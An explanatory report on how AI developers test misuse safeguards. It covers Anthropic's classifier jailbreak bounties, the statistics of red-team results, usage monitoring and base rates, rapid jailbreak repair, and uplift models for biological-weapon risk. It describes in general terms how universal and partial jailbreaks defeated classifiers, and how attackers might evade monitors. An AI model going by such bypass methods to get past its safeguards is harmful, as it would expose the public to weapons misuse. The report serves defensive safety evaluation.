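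Next, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use. System safeguards, such as classifiers, prevent people with access to the model from getting harmful behavior out of it. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and bans, keep out people who would misuse the model. Maintenance safeguards, such as a rapid-response team that repairs classifiers, keep the other two kinds effective over time. The procedure does not cover theft of the model. The Institute accepts that some details of the safeguards are commercially sensitive, so the developer need not share all of them with everyone involved.

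In the third step, the developer gathers evidence that the safeguards work. Red-teamers can attack the whole system or one component at a time. Staff can also replay attacks from existing datasets or have AI systems search for weaknesses. OpenAI's old re-run would be one static test among several. The Institute considers third parties important at this stage, whether they collect evidence themselves, as a bounty platform does, or assess the developer's.

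The fourth step is to plan for retesting. Safeguards that work at release can fail later because people keep inventing jailbreaks, and a launch-day test covers only the start of the six months that the novice can spend. The developer should therefore reassess its safeguards regularly and improve its methods as the field advances.

Finally, the developer combines the evidence and the reassessment plan into a justification that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them. The Institute suggests letting outsiders criticize this document and publishing a version of it, redacted if necessary.

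Because the requirement comes first, a developer cannot quietly adjust it to fit the results, at least if someone outside has seen it. But the Institute lets the developer choose the requirement, so a weak one could pass through all five steps. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template for developers. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses how to base a deployment decision on such tests.

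### Anthropic's first bounty

*Constitutional Classifiers*, published in early 2025 by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, shows how much work the third step can involve. The researchers built a defense out of two classifiers, one that checks the user's message and one that can stop the model's answer partway through. They trained both on artificial examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and what to block. The list for chemical weapons, for instance, allows high-school chemistry but blocks help with obtaining restricted chemicals. When a new threat emerges, the team can change the list and generate new training examples.

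Anthropic did the research in the hope that such a system would reduce the risk from jailbreaks enough for the company to deploy models that had passed its CBRN threshold, according to its announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers*.

Sharma and colleagues concentrated on universal jailbreaks because they thought a non-expert would need three things from a model. It would have to help with the great majority of the steps, give detailed and specific answers, and be reliably correct, since a non-expert cannot check scientific claims. A universal jailbreak meets all three conditions and in effect gives the attacker a model without safeguards.

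The test ran as a bounty program through HackerOne, a company that connects organizations with security testers. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including professors, experienced red-teamers and motivated newcomers. It estimated that 183 of them were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and ran into the classifiers at least three times. Each participant tried to get answers to ten questions about weapons, which Anthropic had chosen so that the questions revealed nothing dangerous. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions it answered.

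An automated grader compared each answer with those of a model that had no safeguards. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half as many points for detail as the unprotected model's answer. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. A stricter standard required matching the unprotected model's detail, and no report met it on more than five questions. Because people can combine several jailbreaks, the researchers also pooled each participant's reports. The best participant's pooled reports met the stricter standard on six questions.

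They estimated from usage logs that participants had spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The published claim of "over 3,000 hours" is roughly the low end of that interval. They calibrated the estimate against participants' self-reported hours, so it could be too high.

One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful content, but a programming error let participants see up to 128 more tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word) before the answer stopped. The researchers did not count this against the classifiers. That is fair when judging the classifiers alone, but an attacker can exploit a failure in any part of the system, so a company has to test the complete product.

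A more serious limitation was that the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's public website, too much for any company to sell it. The researchers therefore built a second system, this time aimed at chemical weapons, with a longer list of permitted content and smaller classifiers. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7 percent more computation. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry, so the students and researchers with the best reasons to ask would see a larger increase than the average suggests.

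But the bounty participants never attacked this second system. The researchers tested it automatically, using 5,681 jailbreak attempts of kinds they had kept out of its training data. It blocked over 95 percent, compared with 14 percent for the same model without classifiers. An attacker might still succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of working, 20 attempts would give a 64 percent chance of at least one dangerous answer. In early 2025, then, the system that had withstood human attackers was not the one Anthropic could practically deploy.

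### Partial jailbreaks and the public challenge

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak in the bounty, since one that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

The disagreement is about how much help an attacker needs. A few answers are of little use to a novice who needs help with every step, but a partial jailbreak could be enough for someone with more training, who may be stuck at only one or two points. Attackers can also share what they find. At the half-detail standard, four reports succeeded on even the most resistant of the ten questions, and more than 30 succeeded on the least resistant. The participants as a group had therefore extracted a half-detailed answer to every question, although no single participant had all ten.

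Sharma and colleagues thought that many of the highest-scoring answers were less useful than their scores implied, because participants had mostly exploited the grading instead of defeating the classifiers. They may well be right, but that would mean the program measured partial success poorly, so its results are not enough to determine how serious the gaps were.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a new challenge to the public, with eight questions arranged as levels. Within six days, someone had passed all eight. According to The Decoder, Jan Leike of Anthropic said that participants had by then spent about 3,700 hours and sent about 300,000 messages in total, and that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

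That had changed by the final count. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* lists 339 participants and $55,000 in rewards for four teams. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, another with a "borderline-universal" one, and the other two with several individual jailbreaks. The success of those last two teams supports Willison's objection, since an attacker who can assemble a set of partial methods does not need a universal one. Anthropic has since acknowledged, in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that its bounty program on the first system turned up one universal jailbreak.

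### A cheaper system under heavier attack

The next study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), tested a system suitable for real use. The researchers first had people attack the older design again, with separate classifiers for messages and answers as before, but set to refuse very little. Participants sent 695,000 queries and found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities", each of which drew out answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours.

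The design held up in the first bounty, when it refused 44 percent of traffic, but attackers found four universal jailbreaks once it refused fewer than one query in 1,000. The questions and the protected models also differed, so the refusal rate may not explain the whole difference. Still, a claim that a type of safeguard resisted thousands of hours of attack means little unless it includes the refusal rate.

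The researchers then replaced the classifier for incoming messages with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the question. This made the system more robust but required 50% more computation. To reduce that, they had a small classifier check every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's own internal activity. The model produces this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

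| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Production queries refused | Computing cost relative to older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

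Cunningham and colleagues measured the final version's refusals on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025. The system passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier and flagged 0.05 percent. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, longer than the quickest find against any of the earlier systems. Nobody obtained half-detailed answers to all eight questions.

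The main result, that nobody found a universal jailbreak, depends partly on the definition of the term. In a footnote, the researchers define it as a jailbreak that consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of the target questions. The one high-risk jailbreak they found got answers to at least six of the eight questions, so it seems to meet this definition and fails only the stricter requirement of answers to all eight. A team deciding whether safeguards suffice should want to know which questions, if any, went unanswered, because the novice might get stuck on those.

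Another, possibly more important, footnote concerns the two-stage system. Participants in the bounty program found no jailbreak that made it answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would. But expert red-teamers outside the program found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty results were therefore accurate for the program's own participants but misleading about what a stronger attacker could do.

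Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar lesson. In February 2026 it set a goal of red-teaming that would surpass its whole bounty program, and it expected the method to involve significant automation. Cunningham and colleagues also thank the UK institute, its US counterpart and the research organization FAR.AI for red-teaming various versions of Anthropic's classifiers.

### What a failure to break in proves

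Suppose 100 testers work independently on a safeguard and all of them fail. If each tester has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 100 fail is (1 − *p*)^100, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 3 percent. A team that sees 100 failures can therefore be 95 percent confident that *p* is below about 3 percent. If *n* testers all fail and *n* is large, the upper limit on *p* is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

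The result is weaker than it sounds, because if *p* were 3 percent, there would be about a 95 percent chance that at least one of another 100 people of the same ability would succeed. To lower the limit to 0.1 percent, the company would need about 3,000 testers to try and all fail.

Anthropic's first bounty had 183 active participants, none of whom found a universal jailbreak, which gives an upper limit of about 1.6 percent on the success rate per participant. The public challenge then produced one clear universal jailbreak among 339 participants, or 0.3 percent. The comparison is loose because the two exercises had different questions and recruited people differently. But the results are compatible, since all 183 participants could have failed even if the success rate was 0.3 percent. The first bounty therefore did not show that no universal jailbreak existed.

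A team could count hours instead of people. If testers found full universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, finding none in 1,736 hours would put that rate below about one per 580 hours, again with 95 percent confidence. But attackers build on what they have learned, so one person working for 1,000 hours may get much further than 100 people working for ten hours each. In the first bounty, active participants spent about 26 hours each on average. Testers later found only one universal jailbreak against the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours.

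The small numbers also make it hard to rank the safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues call the final version the most robust of the four because it had the lowest rate of high-risk finds. If it had been no better than the older design, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four such finds on average, and testers would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. So the evidence favors the final version but doesn't establish that it is more robust. The reduction in computation is much better established.

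All of these limits apply to attackers only if they resemble the testers, who probably had some advantages over real attackers and some disadvantages. Anthropic told its first participants how the defense was designed. It also told most of them which answers had succeeded, which a real novice would usually have no way to know. These advantages made the test harder for the safeguards to pass than some real attacks would be. But Anthropic selected people partly for their ethical judgment, and it paid modestly for expert labor, with $95,000 in total rewards, or about $20 per estimated hour. A motivated, well-funded group could hire better people and keep them working for longer.

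The testers may also not have been independent. If most of them know the same published methods, 100 failures may amount to only a few separate pieces of evidence. The limit also applies only to the version they attacked. A new model, a relaxed setting or an extra feature can make it obsolete, which is why the Institute treats the plan for reassessment as part of the evidence. Even a perfectly representative test would yield only a success rate or the resources an attack requires, and the risk of harm would still have to be estimated from that.

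### Different skills from capability testing

A capability evaluator in biology mainly needs to know biology and how to get the most out of a model. Domain experts developed OpenAI's biological evaluations, which cover laboratory troubleshooting, among other things. Someone then has to find the prompts, tools and settings that bring out the model's best work. OpenAI compares the resulting score with a level it chose beforehand to indicate that the model may have reached the threshold. If the case is unclear, experts can investigate further, for example with laboratory studies.

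Safeguard testing depends more on adversarial machine learning, the study of how to make trained models fail and how to defend them. Testers need to know which past defenses failed and why, and they must adapt when a defense changes. Experience breaking systems is more useful to them than experience with the model's subject. The episode with the 128 extra tokens shows that they also need to understand ordinary software, because a product can leak even when its classifier is right.

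The designers of a bounty must decide whom to admit, what to reveal about the defense, how much feedback to give and what to pay for, and each choice affects what the results mean. Anthropic paid its first participants as soon as an answer reached half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that participants might have found more powerful attacks if they had had a reason to continue. The choice of questions also mattered. Answers to some were at least seven times easier to extract than answers to others, and the researchers recommended using questions that a malicious person would need answered.

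The program also needs someone who can do statistics on rare events. The error in a capability score is fairly easy to estimate because the score rests on many right and wrong answers, but a safeguard test may end with only one successful attack or none. The analyst has to estimate the testers' effort from usage logs, judge how independent the testers were, and set the stopping point in advance. Without a preset stopping point, a company could keep fixing flaws and retesting until a round happened to find none, then report that lucky result.

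The paper by Cunningham and colleagues credits two people with red-teaming the classifiers, a third with supporting the program, three with core development of the probe, and 15 with work on monitoring and infrastructure. The earlier paper came from Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team. The company's capability evaluators may also have contributed, but the published work looks much more like security engineering than biology.

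Red teams still need to combine skill at jailbreaking with subject-matter expertise, because a jailbreak specialist can get confident instructions out of a model without being able to tell whether they would work. In comments on US draft guidance about misuse, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) asked for red teams to include subject-matter experts, learn the common ways of bypassing safeguards, and work with models in realistic deployment settings.

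Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2 percent correctly without a jailbreak, 32.3 percent with the first and 49 percent with the second. A novice using the first would get wrong answers about two-thirds of the time and probably not notice. But the gap between the two suggests that an attacker could find another jailbreak that does less damage, so a team cannot assume that a jailbroken model's answers will be useless. It has to run a capability evaluation on the jailbroken model, which requires people who know how to run one.

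## Estimating the risk left after attack, detection and repair

Red-teaming can show how much effort it takes to get dangerous help from a protected model. To judge whether the safeguards suffice, a frontier-risk team also needs to know how many people will try, how many of them the company will catch, and how long a new jailbreak will keep working. Most of these figures are harder to measure than the effort of an attack, and the team has to combine them all into one estimate of residual risk.

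### Ten harmful conversations in ten million

Usage monitoring is meant to catch people who get past the refusals and classifiers. A monitor's recall is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful. When misuse is rare, a monitor can have high recall but very low precision.

Suppose users have 10 million conversations with a model, and in 10 of them someone seriously seeks help with a biological weapon. A monitor flags 95 percent of the harmful conversations and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It will catch nine or ten of the harmful conversations. But it will also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 1,000 flagged conversations will be harmful.

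This is the base-rate problem. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula, in which *p* is the share of all conversations that are harmful:

precision = (*p* × recall) ÷ (*p* × recall + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate)

Here *p* is one in a million, so nearly all flags are false alarms. Perfect recall would barely change the precision, but fewer false alarms would raise it a great deal.

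| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 49% |

A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent is a realistic starting point, because the final classifier system that Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic, and nearly all of that was presumably harmless. The rate would have to fall to about one in a million before half of the flags were real.

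Courts face the same problem with tools that label defendants as likely to commit violence. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) notes that major studies of pretrial risk tools typically report how well the tools rank people, but rarely their precision at the cutoff for applying the label. A company that published only its monitor's recall would also leave out precision.

### From a flag to a ban or a repair

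The harm from a false flag depends on what the company does with it. An automatic block denies an innocent user one answer. A ban could lock a vaccine researcher out of an account, so a company will usually want a person to review the flag first. If each review takes ten minutes, 10,000 flags take about 1,700 hours. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* warns of alarm fatigue, in which staff who see too many false alarms may ignore real ones. The monitor could then flag 95 percent of harmful conversations while the company acts on far fewer.

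A company can reduce reviewers' load by having a stronger model check the flags first, as Anthropic planned in 2024. If that model keeps 95 percent of the correct flags and discards 99 percent of the false ones, reviewers will see about nine real cases among roughly 110 flags, which is 18 hours of work. But the harmless conversations that the first monitor flagged are mostly ones that look dangerous, such as a virologist's questions about a pathogen, so the second model may well flag them too. If it discards only 90 percent of them, reviewers will still have about 1,000 flags.

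A monitor gets more than one chance to catch a patient attacker. If the novice from the biology example needs 20 conversations and the monitor has only a 20 percent chance of flagging each one, the monitor has about a 99 percent chance of flagging at least one. This assumes that the chances are independent, but wording that gets one conversation past the monitor will probably work in the others. A ban also achieves little if the novice can open a new account the next day.

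Monitoring can reveal new jailbreaks as well as new attackers. In an early deployment under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic combined real-time classifiers with offline monitoring, a bug bounty and threat intelligence from partners to find universal jailbreaks quickly. It would then have to fix the vulnerability before many people exploited it.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a defense can learn from a single example. They gave it one successful attack from each of six known jailbreaking strategies, had a language model write 1,000 variations on each attack, and used the variations to retrain a classifier that screens incoming messages. The success rate of attacks of the same kinds fell by a factor of more than 240. The success rate of altered versions, such as requests in Morse code when the classifier had seen only other ciphers, fell by a factor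 of more than 15. Without the variations, about 12 percent of all these attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3 percent with the full set.

The three target models date from 2023 and 2024, and the experiment didn't test how well a company can find successful jailbreaks, which is a hard part of the job. Peng and colleagues assumed that a company could recognize them afterward, and supplied the examples themselves. In practice, someone has to find those examples among thousands of false flags. The time this takes matters because the model is exposed from the day attackers start using a jailbreak until the day it stops working. A company that takes 89 days to discover a jailbreak leaves its model vulnerable for about three months, even if it then fixes the problem within a day.

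Peng and colleagues also cautioned that rapid repair may not be enough when a single answer can directly cause substantial harm. It is better suited to threats like the novice, who needs repeated help over a long time.

### An example safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could combine such measurements. It shows what a safety case could contain, which Google DeepMind leaves largely open although it requires one for its most dangerous models. The AI Security Institute, which collaborated on the paper, wanted to make safeguard tests "actionable" by setting thresholds at which their results would lead to a decision about deployment.

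The hypothetical developer in the example has a model too capable for an inability argument, so it has to show that its safeguards keep expected harm below a threshold, *T*. *T* could be a number of deaths per year or an amount of financial damage, but Clymer and colleagues do not propose a value. To set one, a company would first have to translate its framework's risk levels into numbers, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all left out.

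The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

The developer starts with red-teaming. Experts write a set of requests that represents what the novice would need, and each tester tries to get as many of them answered as possible. Each tester's results form a curve relating the time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests answered. The developer combines the curves and extrapolates from them.

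Bans would keep interrupting the testers and make the curves erratic, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. During the main test, testers keep their accounts but are told when they would have lost one, and the developer adds time to their total for each loss. To find out how much time to add, a second team tries to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers cannot use. If a tester gets 20 answers in 30 hours but would have lost four accounts, and each new account takes 15 hours to obtain, the developer records 90 hours.

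The test also has to account for repair. The developer updates its defenses every 24 hours, and the experts in the example think a novice could not benefit from more than three answers a day. A tester with a universal jailbreak could submit all the requests before the next update, so the test would understate the value of patching. The developer therefore also updates the defenses during the test whenever a tester has obtained three answers.

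### From hours of effort to expected harm

Next, the developer puts these results into an uplift model, which estimates the extra harm that the protected model causes compared with a world without it. For any situation, expected harm per year is

*a* × *D* × (average chance that an attempt succeeds)

where *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the expected damage from a success. The chance of success grows with the time a novice puts in, so the developer needs one curve for how the chance grows and another estimate of how long novices are willing to continue. The average takes both into account. In the paper's notation it is ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*, where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t* and *f*(*t*) describes how many novices invest that much time.

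Experts estimate the success curve for a world without the AI model, then use capability tests to estimate a second curve for the model without safeguards. The red-team results shift this second curve to the right, because every answer now takes longer to get:

*p*<sub>protected</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unprotected</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

Here *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is how many the novice would make per day without obstacles, and *E*(*r*) is the time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

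Suppose a novice with an unprotected model would make two requests a day and have a 10 percent chance of success after 200 requests, or 100 days. If getting 200 answers past the safeguards takes another 150 days, the novice needs 250 days to reach the same 10 percent chance. If 30 percent of novices would continue for 100 days but only 5 percent for 250, the safeguards reduce the number who reach that chance to one-sixth of what it would have been.

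The uplift is the expected harm with the protected model minus the expected harm without any model. The paper's formula for a world without the model uses the curve for the unprotected model, which is apparently a misprint. Taken literally, the formula would mean that releasing a protected model could never increase risk.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model, and they acknowledge that some are false but argue that all can be made conservative:

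1. A novice cannot succeed in less than two weeks.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are evenly spread over time.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
4. The AI model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, whether or not there are safeguards.
6. Novices make a fixed number of requests a day and would not meaningfully benefit from more.

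The fourth assumption seems hard to make conservative without changing the model. An AI system might help a novice choose a deadlier pathogen, which would increase *D*, or persuade more people that an attack is feasible, which would increase *a*. A developer could raise both estimates to allow for this, but could not tell from the red-team results how much to raise them.

### The threshold and the signal after release

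The developer deploys the model only if its estimated risk is below *T*, and continues red-teaming while the model is in use. Testers may spend months on an attack, search the internet for new methods and buy jailbreaks on black markets with as much money as a novice might have. A bug bounty could serve the same purpose. If the uplift model predicts that risk will exceed *T*, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

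Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the month is arbitrary, but the uplift model can be used to check it. They simulated a deployment in which novices begin their attempts at different times and a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards. Risk rose quickly after the jailbreak appeared and eventually leveled off. In this example, risk took three months to exceed *T*, so a one-month response was fast enough.

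The three months came from the parameters the researchers chose, so it would be a mistake for a company to copy this result. If a novice could use the jailbreak to cause large-scale harm within days, a month would be far too long. The developer also needs risk at release to be far enough below the threshold *T* that it stays below while the developer responds.

Much of the evidence in the finished safety case is expert judgment about whether the set of requests is representative, whether the model's assumptions are conservative and what values its parameters should have. Clymer and colleagues call the model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They also think this kind of argument is hard to make if there are many routes to a harm or if an attacker needs only a few answers.

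### An illustrative calculation

A simpler calculation, using invented figures, shows how attack, detection and repair combine. Suppose 100 people a year would try to carry out a biological attack with a model's help, and a model without safeguards would raise each person's chance of success by one percentage point. That would lead to an average of one extra successful attack a year.

Now add the safeguards. Only 20 percent of the attackers persist long enough to get past the refusals and classifiers, and the company catches half of those in time to stop them. The other half get the full uplift:

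100 × 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.1 extra successes a year

The safeguards have removed 90 percent of the risk from the model, leaving an average of one extra successful attack every ten years. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people an attack would kill and how much risk the company has decided to accept.

Then someone publishes a jailbreak. While it works, 80 percent of attackers get past the safeguards and the company catches only a quarter of them, so extra successes occur at a rate of 0.6 a year. If the company takes *d* days to repair it, the total for the year is

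0.1 + 0.5 × *d*/365

| Situation | Extra successes in the year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No public jailbreak | 0.10 | 10% |
| Repair after 7 days | 0.11 | 10% |
| Repair after 30 days | 0.14 | 13% |
| Repair after 90 days | 0.22 | 20% |
| No repair all year | 0.60 | 45% |
| No safeguards | 1.00 | 63% |

The last column assumes that successes are independent. A jailbreak repaired after a week adds almost nothing to the year's risk, while one repaired after 90 days roughly doubles it. If the company had set its threshold at 0.15 extra successes a year, a jailbreak could work for about 36 days before the year's total exceeded that threshold. The repair team can therefore derive its deadline from the risk estimate.

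The 36-day limit applies to all of that year's jailbreaks combined. Ten jailbreaks that each work for a week would bring the total to about 0.20, almost as much as one that works for 90 days. A company that repaired each jailbreak very quickly could still fail if people kept finding new ones.

The formula assumes that the danger starts when the jailbreak appears and ends when it is repaired. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, risk rises quickly after a jailbreak but takes time to reach its new level, so a week-long jailbreak might matter even less than the table suggests. However, the novice could spend that week saving answers to every question they expect to have, and the repair would not delete them. The sixth assumption in the example safety case excludes this possibility. Saved answers would be less useful for solving unexpected laboratory problems, but they might be enough for someone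 with more training.

### Doubts about the numbers

The calculation's figure of 100 attackers is a guess. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a six-parameter model of individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti drew on past bioterrorism cases, comparable events in other fields, expert interviews and a forecasting survey. He estimated that about three in every 100 million people with a science degree would try to make a virus in a given year. Taken at face value, his central figures imply only a few would-be attackers a year worldwide. With three attackers instead of 100, the protected total would fall from 0.1 to 0.003.

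Righetti also assumes that the share of science graduates who would attempt an attack doubles once AI can coach them through the laboratory work and planning, whereas Clymer and colleagues keep the number of attempts fixed. In Righetti's model, this help raises the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by such an attack from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent if nobody adds safeguards. His 90 percent range for the higher figure is 0.15 to 13 percent.

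Experts disagree at least as widely and have erred in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters. Most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The median expert thought such a capability would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3 to 1.5 percent.

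Forecasters then erred in the opposite direction, overestimating how well novices with language models would do in a laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with only the internet and others with language models as well. The median forecast was that 27 percent of those with language models would complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2 percent did, compared with 6.6 percent of those without.

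This difference was not statistically significant, but that does not prove uplift was zero. If the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error was seven or eight percentage points, too large to detect the one-point uplift in the calculation. Detecting it would take about 10,000 people in each group. The trial also used models from summer 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

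A single figure for uplift also hides differences between the stages of an attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) divides a biological attack into six stages and notes that some mainly require information, while in others the barriers are mostly physical or depend on hands-on skill. A model that is excellent at the informational stages might add little to the chance of completing all six.

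In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if companies protected their models against jailbreaks and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. The forecast does not separate the effect of the AI safeguards from that of the screening, and an AI company can control only the safeguards.

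The safeguards may also fail together. The calculation multiplies the 20 percent who get past the classifiers by the half whom monitoring misses. This is valid only if monitoring misses half of the people who get past the classifiers. Those people are probably better than average at avoiding detection. If the company catches only 10 percent of them, the total rises from 0.1 to 0.18. A disguise that works on the classifiers may also work on the monitor, particularly if the company trained both on the same examples.

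In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found that modelers usually assume parameters are independent, rarely for a good reason. Estimating the dependencies is difficult, since ten parameters have 45 pairs that might be related.

Detection is hard to validate because harmful cases are rare. If there are ten in 10 million conversations, a reviewer reading at random would have to go through about a million to find one, so nobody can count the cases the monitor missed. A company has to measure recall on attacks it knows about instead. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lists testing the company's monitoring systems among its goals. But as with red-teaming, results from such tests apply to real attackers only if those attackers resemble the testers.

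Even people may disagree about which cases are harmful. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, reports that human annotators who rated its cases from 0 to 5 reached an agreement score of only 0.469, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Attempts to make weapons, which the test does not include, may be easier to recognize. But a measured recall of 95 percent is still unreliable if the labels used to calculate it are unreliable.

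These uncertainties multiply. The ranges below are invented, but none of them seems absurd given the evidence.

| Input | Low-risk value | Value used above | High-risk value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers per year | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Uplift per attacker | 0.1 points | 1 point | 5 points |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Share of those whom the company catches | 80% | 50% | 20% |
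| Extra successes per year | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 20 |

The inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so the realistic range of risk is narrower. Risk modelers can estimate it with Monte Carlo sampling, which draws thousands of random combinations of inputs and records the results. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for cyberattacks, using the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the harm. It samples from each expert's estimates separately and then combines the results, which preserves disagreements that an average would hide but doesn't reduce the uncertainty.

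The historical record can rule out only the highest estimates, such as 20 successful attacks a year, because people would notice that many. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 a year would take about 30 years without a successful attack, and the models and safeguards would change many times in that period. Jackson and colleagues consider it fundamentally difficult to validate a risk model, because the evidence would come from the disasters the model is meant to help prevent.

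### The case for explicit guesses

Defenders of such models accept most of these criticisms. Clymer and colleagues believe that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, and Righetti argues that numbers expose the assumptions experts disagree about. A team that only calls its residual risk "low" is also assuming how many people will attack and how many it will catch, but nobody can see those assumptions. If it writes down 100 attackers, a terrorism expert can reply that three would be more realistic. Both Righetti and Clymer's group have put interactive versions of their models online so that others can try their own figures.

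Explicit estimates can also change when evidence arrives, and anyone can see by how much. After the laboratory trial, 65 of the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey responded to its result with new estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, from an accident or an attack. The original estimates had varied widely, with a quarter of forecasters at or below 0.005 percent and another quarter at or above 1 percent. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the estimates for various possible results of a future trial came noticeably closer together. Conformity may explain some of this change, because participants had also seen one another's forecasts.

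A model with unreliable totals can still be useful for comparing safeguards. In the illustrative calculation, repair after 90 days leads to about twice as many extra successes as repair after seven. The ratio is the same for three attackers or 1,000, because the number of attackers scales both totals equally. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about models that produce very different estimates of damage but identify the same measure as most helpful. A team could reasonably use such a model to decide whether its next engineer should work on faster repair or better detection.

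Judging whether the safeguards suffice is harder, because it requires an estimate of the total risk. Jackson and colleagues think that thresholds may call for conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. Many current risk models may give estimates closer to a lower bound, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. If a company compares a central estimate for one kind of attack with its threshold for all biological misuse, the result will look safer than it should.

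If a team responds to this uncertainty by choosing cautious values, the caution multiplies too. If it doubles the number of attackers, the uplift, the share who get past the safeguards and the share whom it fails to catch, its estimate becomes 16 times as high. That would be 1.6 extra successes a year with safeguards, more than the original estimate without them, and the company might withhold a useful model unnecessarily. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations this conservative risk "crying wolf", and they leave the problem of making less cautious but reliable estimates to future work.

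## Published judgments on biological misuse since May 2025

The first companies to judge real safeguards against biological misuse, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued in qualitative terms and did not publish a number for the residual risk. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic wrote that nobody could yet ground such a number in solid real-world statistics. The companies' first judgments covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent in July, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and OpenAI's GPT-5 in August.

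### Safeguards before proof of danger

All four judgments were precautionary. No company had shown that its model could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon, but none had ruled it out.

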